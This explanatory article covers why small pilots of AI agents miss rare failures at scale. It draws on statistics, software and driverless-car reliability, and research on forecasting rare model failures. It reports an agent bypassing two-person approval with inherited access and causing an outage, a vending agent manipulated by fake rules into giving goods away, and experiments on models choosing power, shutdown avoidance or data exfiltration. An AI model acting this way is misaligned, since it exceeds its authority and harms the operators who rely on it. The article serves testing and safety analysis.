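# Why small pilots of AI agents miss failures that appear at scale

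## What does a pilot of an AI agent test, and how does deployment differ from it?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools, such as a database search, a command line or a payment system, and acting on the results. Before a company gives an agent to all its customers or employees, it usually runs a pilot, which is a trial with few users, few runs and close supervision. A good pilot catches common failures but is much worse at catching scale-dependent failures, which are absent or very unlikely in a pilot and become likely as the agent handles more runs, stranger inputs and longer tasks, with more copies of it working at once. Drug trials have the same limitation, because a drug's rarest harms may appear only after approval, when far more people take it.

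### What an agent consists of

A model by itself only takes in text and produces text. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, explains that a model can output a request to use a tool but needs a harness to carry it out. The harness, which some engineers call a scaffold, is the software that runs the tools, keeps the history of the task and controls what text the model receives at each step. The same model can behave quite differently in another harness, which is why *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, treats a test of an agent as a test of model and harness together. A pilot therefore tests one model in one harness with one set of tools.

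A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. A step is one cycle within a run, in which the model chooses an action, the harness carries it out, and the model receives the result. Because a model's output varies, an agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at the same task in the next.

The context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to working memory, is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. It holds the agent's instructions, the conversation, earlier steps and tool results. The largest Claude models can hold up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When the window fills up, the harness must make room, often by compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a shorter version.

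Exposure is the amount of use in which a given failure could have occurred, counted in runs, steps, hours or, for a drug, patients. Five hundred short runs provide a fair amount of exposure to mistakes that happen in short runs, but none to a mistake that takes 300 steps to develop.

### A refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop builds a customer-service agent that reads a customer's message, looks up the order, compares it with the returns policy, and then pays a refund, declines it or passes the case to an employee. Ten employees test it in 500 runs of about 20 steps each and review every action before it takes effect. The pilot goes well, and the shop opens the agent to its customers.

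| | Pilot | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 500 in total | 1,000,000 a month |
| Length of a run | about 20 steps | mostly about 20 steps, sometimes 1,000 |
| Steps | about 10,000 in total | 20 million a month or more |
| People using the agent | 10 employees | the shop's customers |
| Context | a small part of the window | sometimes a full window, with compaction |
| Copies at work at once | at most 10 | about 230, if a run lasts ten minutes |
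| Supervision | every action reviewed | few runs reviewed |

The simplest difference is the number of runs. A fault that occurs in one run in 10,000 would probably not appear in the pilot, but it would appear about a hundred times a month in a deployment with a million monthly runs. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small sample can detect. That reasoning applies to testing whether the agent has improved, but it gives no reason to expect that 50 tasks, or even 500, will reveal a rare fault.

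Inputs also become more varied. The employees know the returns policy and write the sort of request they expect from customers. Real customers send photographs of the wrong parcel, argue about three orders in one message, or lie. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that no test can cover this fully because agents are meant to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the sequences of actions they might take. Thorough testing of many-step behaviour also costs more than most companies can afford. The mix of requests also keeps changing. Engineers who run the computing platforms behind agents face the same problem, and *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) treats live traffic as the final benchmark because no recorded sample fully matches it and new tools and user habits keep appearing.

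Long runs are rare, so a small pilot can easily contain none. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The median turn, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, about sixty times as long. A random sample of 500 turns would more likely than not include none that long. Longer runs also fill more of the context window. If each step of the refund agent adds 1,000 tokens, a 20-step run takes up 2% of a million-token window and a 1,000-step run fills it, so a pilot with only short runs never triggers compaction.

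Many copies of an agent running at once can interfere with one another because they share databases, payment systems and limits on computing power. Careful testers remove this interference. Anthropic, for example, advises starting every test run from a clean environment, because leftover files or exhausted memory can make several runs fail together and distort the results. This is right for measuring a single agent, but it leaves out the failures that copies cause one another.

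Each run gets less supervision in deployment because reviewing every action would take too much staff time. At ten seconds an action, reviewing the pilot's 10,000 steps takes about 28 hours, which ten people can finish in an afternoon. Reviewing deployment's 20 million steps a month would take more than 55,000 hours, or about 350 full-time employees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes the judgement that people cannot approve every action as chains of actions grow longer.

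When deployment removes human review, the pilot's record becomes a less reliable guide to the errors the agent will cause. If an employee blocks a wrong refund during the pilot, the shop's accounts show no error, although the agent made one. A team can recover some of this missing information by counting the actions that reviewers reject. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a support agent that proposes actions for human operators to accept or correct, while the team tracks the share they accept. That share still doesn't show how the agent would behave after an uncorrected error, because each correction puts the run back on course. If an operator corrects step 11, for example, the team can't see what the agent would have done at step 12 without the correction.

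Reviewers also have information that the agent lacks. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes agents that help run an industrial recommendation system, and its statistics on human review come from a pilot of 16 runs over eight days with test users. Its developers kept a person at the decision points partly because the model's diagnoses could be coherent and still break business rules it had no access to, and partly because operators acted on knowledge that nobody had written down for the agent, such as an upcoming sales campaign.

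### More of the same, or something different

Some of these failures come from scale alone. Suppose the refund agent misreads a price once in 10,000 runs, and the deployment brings the same kinds of request as the pilot. The chance of failure per run stays the same, but the agent runs more often. A longer pilot would eventually reveal the fault, and its required length can be estimated statistically.

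Other failures occur because deployment brings different users, data or permissions. These change the chance of failure per run, and the new chance cannot be measured by adding runs under the old conditions. If the employees never forge a receipt, 500,000 pilot runs are no better than 500 at showing how the agent treats forged receipts. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving permissions. In 2025, Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person approval required for production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. A pilot with ordinary access rights could not have produced that outage.

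The Kiro incident is one of 695 documented incidents that Wang and colleagues sorted into 12 kinds of failure between people and agents. All 12 kinds occurred both when users took part in each contribution and when the agent led the work. Greater autonomy changed the form of a failure, how far its effects reached, and whether anyone could undo it. So the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how much work it completes between human checks. Public incident records over-represent failures that attract attention, so they establish that these failures happen but not how often.

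Most real cases involve both scale and changed conditions, because scale itself changes the conditions. More users means more kinds of user, and a volume too large to review forces a company to supervise less. Which cause applies can also depend on how the pilot chose its inputs. If a pilot misses a fraudster who appears once in 50,000 requests, the cause is scale if it drew its requests at random from real customers, but changed conditions if employees made the requests up.

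A newsroom experiment in late 2025 shows how hard it is to separate the causes afterwards. In an account that To Vima republished, Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* describes an agent called Claudius, which ran a vending machine in the newspaper's office, set its prices and dealt with customers by chat. Claudius kept strictly to its rules when only a handful of colleagues were in the chat. Then Stern let in nearly 70 journalists. One of them exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent over several hours and talked it into a giveaway. Another cited a fake company rule, and the agent cut every price to zero. The business had soon lost more than $1,000.

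The agent had more users, they were more determined to break it, and their conversations were longer. Its context window also held more text, which Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suspected was a cause. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was also older. A second version, with a newer model and a supervising agent, resisted for a while and then accepted forged board minutes. Nobody varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which of them mattered most. But the agent's good behaviour with a few cooperative colleagues was poor evidence of how it would behave in the weeks that followed.

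### How companies pilot and restrict agents

Often-quoted figures on the share of AI pilots that "fail" mostly measure business return, so they are of little help here. The most systematic evidence on practice comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which studied people building agents between April and November 2025. The researchers received 306 valid responses to a 47-question online questionnaire and analysed the 86 about systems in production or in a pilot. They also interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each, 14 with agents in full production and six in the final stages of a pilot.

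Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agents ran before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they checked quality, 74% relied on human judgement. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with known answers) and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use.

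Companies also limited what a mistake could affect. Of the deployed agents, 52% served the company's own employees, and interviewed teams said they deliberately started internally because errors do less harm there and help is close by. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One such agent diagnoses faults in live systems and leaves the repair to engineers. Three other teams kept the agent in an isolated copy of the real system until its work had passed checks. A model upgrade can also change an agent's conditions, even with no additional users. Some teams kept old models running after an upgrade because the new model broke a working agent.

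The sample favours the researchers' professional networks and projects that survived long enough to reach users. Pan and colleagues also pool pilots with full production, so their figures cannot show how much a typical company loosens its controls between the two. But they show that many agents in use in 2025 still operated under close to pilot conditions. An agent could have many users without being scaled up in every other respect. Among the 35 respondents who reported user numbers, 26% had tens of thousands to more than a million users a day. The refund agent, with its 1,000-step runs and little review, goes well beyond what most of these teams allowed, so years of trouble-free ten-step runs would be little evidence of how it would perform.

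Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about software development for *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026). In production, seven companies used only assistants, four used agents for bounded tasks, and one used several agents together. Four of the 12 had experimented with uses they did not trust in daily work. Work still had to pass human review, which became harder to sustain as the agents produced more.

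Usage records show that people give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had partly replaced approving actions in advance with watching and stepping in. Among Anthropic's other customers, humans were involved in 67% of tool calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. These figures come from a model's classifications of one company's traffic and may miss checks that customers carry out elsewhere. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports the same shift at one firm, where developers began by confirming every file edit and command and switched to autonomous mode as their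 confidence grew.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 52.3% checked the result once the agent had finished, while 30.8% reviewed its changes step by step. Checking afterwards suits code, because a developer can discard it before anyone uses it, but by the time anyone checks a finished run of the refund agent, the money has left the account.

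## How many trouble-free runs does it take to rule out a rare failure?

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, a team needs about 3,000 runs. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, it needs about 30,000. The refund agent's 500-run pilot is far smaller than either. Even 30,000 runs are enough only if they are independent and resemble the runs the agent will handle after release.

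### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Let p be the probability that a run fails in a particular way, and n the number of runs. One run avoids the failure with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next, all n runs avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the refund agent misreads a price in one of every 10,000 runs, the chance that the error appears at least once in a pilot of 500 runs is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. About 19 out of 20 such pilots would therefore show no misread prices, even though the agent would make about 100 of these errors in its first million runs.

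Setting the formula equal to 95% and solving for n gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999), or about 30,000 runs. That is 60 times the size of the original pilot. The shop's employees would need almost 1,700 hours to review that many runs, yet the deployed agent completes them in less than a day. Drug developers have the same problem, which is why one vaccine trial enrolled about 70,000 infants to check for a rare harm.

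The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only half of the misread prices, they see one only once in 20,000 runs, and the shop needs 60,000 runs instead of 30,000.

### What a clean record shows

In practice a team doesn't know p. It has a clean record and wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual approach is to find the rate at which n clean runs in a row would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

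(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave the rule for samples of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

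For the refund agent, 500 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such pilots would have no failures. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but a pilot of this size can't rule out a rate of 0.6%, which would mean 6,000 failures in a million runs.

| Clean runs | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 failure would have appeared | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million runs at that bound |
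|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.9% | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 26% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 0.001% | 10 |

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies two shortcomings of the rule. It is no longer as simple once a failure has occurred. With one failure in 500 runs, the upper bound is about 4.7/500, or 0.95%. The rule also becomes too pessimistic when an analyst combines several bounds. Suppose the shop watches for ten kinds of serious failure and sees none in 500 runs. Adding up ten bounds of 0.6% gives 6%, but the bound for all ten together is still 0.6%, because all 500 runs were free of every kind.

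After a failure is fixed, it is unclear whether the earlier clean runs still count. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards. This is a particular problem for agents, because a reworded instruction or a new model can affect every run, so the cautious choice is to restart the count after each fix.

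### Why 500 runs can count as 46

Runs by the same user tend to be alike. One person asks for similar things in similar words, so if an employee never mentions a discount code, 50 of that employee's runs provide no evidence about discount codes. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimated rate. If each user contributes m runs, and the results of any two runs by the same user have correlation ρ, then:

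design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The formula accounts for each run sharing its user with m − 1 others and partly repeating their results. If the correlation is zero, the design effect is 1 and every run counts in full. If the correlation is 1, all of a user's runs have the same result and together count as one run.

Suppose each of the ten employees in the refund pilot carried out 50 runs. If the correlation between runs by the same employee is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, and the 500 runs give about as much information as 500/10.8, or 46, independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 6.5% instead of 0.6%. This correction is rough, because the shop can't measure how strongly failures cluster in a pilot that had none. It would have to estimate the correlation from something more common, such as how often reviewers correct the agent's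 wording for each employee.

More runs by the same ten people barely help. With a correlation of 0.2, ten users can never provide more than the equivalent of 50 independent runs, even if each carries out 3,000. A hundred users with five runs each would have a design effect of 1.8, so their 500 runs would count as about 278. A company with a fixed testing budget should therefore usually add users before adding runs per user. Runs can also cluster by product, by day or by the template testers use for their requests.

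### How much the pilot hasn't covered

The Good-Turing estimate gives a rough measure of what a pilot has missed. I. J. Good published it in 1953, developing an idea from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. To compute it, an analyst sorts the observations into types, counts the types that occurred exactly once, and divides that count by the total number of observations. The result estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new type.

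Suppose the first 20 requests to the refund agent consist of eight wrong sizes, six late parcels, three damaged items, one gift without a receipt, one payment split between two cards and one return from abroad. Three types occurred only once, so the chance that request 21 is of a new type is about 3/20, or 15%. This estimate comes from comparing each request with the other 19. For 17 of the requests, the others include one of the same type. For the remaining three, or 15%, they don't, so those requests were new relative to the others.

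If 30 types of request appeared exactly once in the 500-run pilot, the estimate would be 6%. With the same mix of requests in deployment, about 60,000 of the first million runs would be of types the pilot never included. The agent may handle most of them well, but the pilot provides no direct evidence that it will.

The same method works for failures. Suppose a pilot of 500 runs produced 12 failures of seven types, and five of those types occurred only once. The chance that the next run reveals a new type of failure is about 5/500, or 1%. The chance that the next *failure* is of a new type is about 5/12, which suggests that the team's list of failure types is still far from complete. If the pilot produced no failures, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. The team then has to use the rule of three, unless it also recorded near-failures from which it can extrapolate.

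The result depends on how finely the analyst sorts the observations, since narrower categories leave more types that occur only once. It also applies only to further observations from the same source. A count of employees' requests can predict how often employees will make a new type of request, but customers may do so much more often.

### Earlier limits in software and driverless cars

Software engineers met this problem decades ago, with much stricter targets. Civil aviation regulators required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would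 expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The common bugs appear early, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. Such a fault would almost never cause an error on one machine, but it would cause about one a year across 5,000 machines.

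Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a tester with no prior knowledge should expect after a period without failures. If software has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. If we count runs instead of hours, the refund agent would have an even chance of another 500 failure-free runs after its 500-run pilot, but only about a 0.05% chance of a million.

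Few agents need to be as reliable as an aircraft's flight controls, and testers can often run them faster than they would work in normal use. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that can be tested this way. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their target falls to 1.32 years. The shop could complete 30,000 ten-minute runs in ten hours by running 500 copies of its agent against simulated customers.

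Someone still has to decide whether each result is correct, which can take longer than the run itself. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the question after about 20 years and found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts were now whether testers could trust the simulation and the procedure for judging the results. If one model writes all 30,000 simulated customers, they may also share its patterns and vary less than their number suggests, so the design effect could be large.

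The same limit became widely known through driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate shows that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars matched the human injury rate. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously over six years. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that it might be impossible to measure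 safety accurately until many of the cars were on the road.

That is largely what happened. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles through March, so at the same pace the fleet would have passed 275 million in July.

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* lists a fatal collision in San Francisco in January 2025, when a car travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. The Waymo was waiting at a red light, but the death still counts because the human benchmark includes every death regardless of fault. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistical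 test of fatal crashes.

The evidence on more common harms is much better. Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 82% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that the company's cars were involved in crashes at a 68% lower rate over about 50 million driverless miles.

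A driverless car's failure rate, like an agent's, depends on its surroundings. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. In a city with worse drivers, cars running the same software would probably crash more often.

Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions, because dividing them by version would leave too few for each comparison. To decide whether a new version is ready, it relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by test results, that the risk is acceptable. A company that changes its agent's model every few months has the same difficulty. It can either pool the records of several different agents or judge the newest one on a short record.

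### When prior knowledge can stand in for runs

Before a pilot begins, a company knows how it built its agent, how similar agents have behaved and which safeguards surround this one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts who have seen no failures should include such knowledge in their calculations. Starting assumptions meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions, and a deliberately cautious bound can lead to poor decisions when someone uses it in a later calculation. This is a fair criticism of relying on the rule of three alone, because a shop that has used a nearly identical agent for a year has far more evidence than its latest 500 runs.

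But the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior knowledge. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior confidence works like a stock of earlier clean runs. If the shop's knowledge is worth 30,000 of them, it can expect an even chance of another 30,000 clean runs before the pilot and 30,500 after it. The pilot barely changes the estimate, so the conclusion is only as good as the reasons for choosing 30,000. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem similarly concluded that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

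Littlewood and Strigini examined several possible sources of that confidence, including a developer's track record. If all n past uses of a development method succeeded, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next use succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target. The record helps only if the new product is similar to the earlier ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between pieces of software. Measuring it is at least as hard for two AI models, whose behaviour can differ in ways their developers did not plan.

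Adding a second system to check the first also helps less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. Suppose the refund agent misses 1% of forged receipts and a separate checking model also misses 1%. If their mistakes were independent, one forgery in 10,000 would get past both. In experiments, separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A very good forgery may well get past both models. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them, but not dramatically more.

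Prior knowledge is most useful when it concerns a simple safeguard outside the agent. British guidelines for nuclear power never allowed engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which encouraged them to add separate safety mechanisms. The shop can do something similar by making its payment system reject any refund larger than the amount the customer paid. The agent may still misread prices, but the shop no longer needs 30,000 agent runs to rule out refunds above that amount, because it can directly test the payment rule, which is a few lines of ordinary code with few cases to check.

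Knowing what triggers a failure can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose one request in 1,000 includes a forged receipt. If the agent correctly rejects 300 forged receipts in a row, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate for forgeries, and therefore an upper bound of one in 100,000 requests on wrong refunds from this cause. Establishing the same bound with randomly chosen requests would take 300,000 runs. The smaller test is enough only if the test forgeries resemble those customers send and about one request in 1,000 includes a forgery.

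Without such a figure, a team can't tell which of the failures it finds matter most. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an extreme example from driverless cars, in which tests of dangerous scenarios uncover only "5,000-year bugs". Fixing those might improve safety less than fixing a smaller number of "5-year bugs" found in ordinary driving. Targeted tests also can't cover triggers that nobody has thought of. To find those, the shop still needs many runs with real customers, which it can collect only by expanding the agent's use in stages.

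## Can rare failures be forecast before release?

Some rare failures can be forecast before release. A team that records only whether each run passed or failed can't distinguish an agent that never came close to failing in 500 runs from one that nearly failed in 50 of them. Researchers have developed two methods that learn more from a test. Tail extrapolation measures how close a model comes to failing on each input and extrapolates from the worst cases to a larger number of inputs. Deployment simulation gives a new model the openings of real past conversations and counts how often it misbehaves. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from single answers by chat models, and neither method can forecast a failure whose trigger is missing from the test inputs.

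### How close a model comes to failing

A model may answer a query safely one time and harmfully another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows a given unwanted behaviour. Suppose the shop gives its model the same customer message 10,000 times, and three of the answers approve a refund without proof of purchase. The message's elicitation probability is then about 0.03%.

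Small but real probabilities of this kind are common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no tricks to bypass the training. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each and chose the most likely token at every step. When it gave 10,000 varied answers per request, it produced at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

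These probabilities add up across a deployment, as failure rates do across runs. If a model answers 100,000 queries once each, and each query has an elicitation probability of one in 50,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 86%, even though no single query looks dangerous. A larger deployment also brings stranger queries, some much riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues tried to forecast how risky the worst queries would be.

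### Projecting the worst cases

Their calculation has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries like those the model will receive, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a riskier query.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate what fraction of all queries would score at least as high as each. In a sample of 1,000, this is about one in 1,000 for the highest score and one in 100 for the tenth.
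4. Fit a straight line through those ten points: log(fraction) = a × score + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set the fraction to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives −(log n + b)/a. Convert the result back into a probability.

The scores use a double logarithm because a probability can't exceed 1. A straight line through the probabilities themselves would soon pass that limit, but a score can be any number and still convert back into a valid probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For a wide class of distributions, the logarithm of the fraction falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises.

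In an invented example, the shop tests 1,000 customer messages. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1%, and the tenth riskiest 0.01%.

| Number of messages | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | −2.22 | test |
| 1,000 | 1% | −1.53 | test |
| 10,000 | 10% | −0.83 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 32% | −0.14 | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in messages adds 0.69 to the score, which is equivalent to taking the square root of the probability. If the shop had collected only one answer to each of the 1,000 messages, it would almost certainly have seen no failure. According to the forecast, 100,000 messages will probably include one that the model gets wrong about a third of the time.

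### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests, written by another AI model, for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000.

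They compared this with a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for tail extrapolation. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, since they may lead a company to release a model it should have held back. The difference also shows that a model's behaviour on typical requests is a poor guide to its behaviour on the worst ones.

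The average error was still large, a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the log-normal method. Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some must have missed by far more. Many of these misses involved probabilities too small to matter, because the researchers usually measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence. That chance can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities, but it excludes answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

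In a separate experiment on misaligned choices, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the text a developer puts before a user's messages, to give a model different jobs and personalities. They then tried these prompts on the same model and asked it multiple-choice questions in which the misaligned option would gain it power, keep it from being shut down or copy its data elsewhere. Tail extrapolation forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice with an average error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. The errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18, when no prompt in the sample had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, which is when a team most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

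None of these tests went beyond about a thousand times the sample size, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running all of them. The refund agent's first month is 2,000 times the size of its pilot, which is outside the tested range.

### When the sample lacks a rare kind of input

Tail extrapolation treats the worst queries in deployment as more extreme versions of the worst ones in the sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines the case where they are a different kind of query. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. If the model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on these rare ones, no method can forecast the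 failures from common prompts alone.

They separated the forecast's error by source. Chance variation in the sample usually makes the forecast too high. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, the paper's earlier version, described this as the safer direction. Curvature in the true line can push the forecast either way. A missing kind of input makes it too low, and this error can outweigh the others.

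Small samples of real users' prompts seem to miss whole categories of request, which makes the forecast too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured the chance that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for a set of 2,050 others, which was only eight times as large. Jones and colleagues generated all their requests about a given substance from a single instruction, so their samples were less likely to lack a whole category. Their 34% rate of underestimates may therefore be too low for a public that makes many kinds of request.

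Schwarzer and Niekum trained models to make their failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small sample and a pretend deployment, measured the forecast's error, and trained the model to reduce it. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold. However, a model trained only for predictability can also become predictable by failing more often. In one run without a safeguard, the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They prevented this by letting a prompt's score influence training only when that would lower the prompt's risk. They have tried the method only on models of up to eight billion parameters, far smaller than the best commercial ones, and a shop that rents its model from a developer couldn't use it.

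### Making a rare failure common

Measuring an elicitation probability can take tens of thousands of answers when failures are rare, and a team has to repeat the measurement for every query. Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed by collecting them from a version of the model that fails more often and then correcting for the difference.

Angell and colleagues made a less safe version of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it wrote. Suppose that such a version of the refund model wrongly approves a certain request in 20% of its answers, and that each of these wrong answers is 2,000 times more likely to come from the altered model than from the original. Each failure then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original model is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model would contain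 about 100 failures, while 500 from the original would probably contain none. In their tests, the method matched plain sampling from the original model with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

These estimates showed that risk can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to make them more persuasive. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A team that tests one version of a request therefore learns little about what will happen when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words. The researchers could still use 30% of the rewordings to forecast the highest risks among the other 70%, but they split the rewordings at random, so both groups contained versions of the same requests. Forecasting the risk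 of new requests would be harder.

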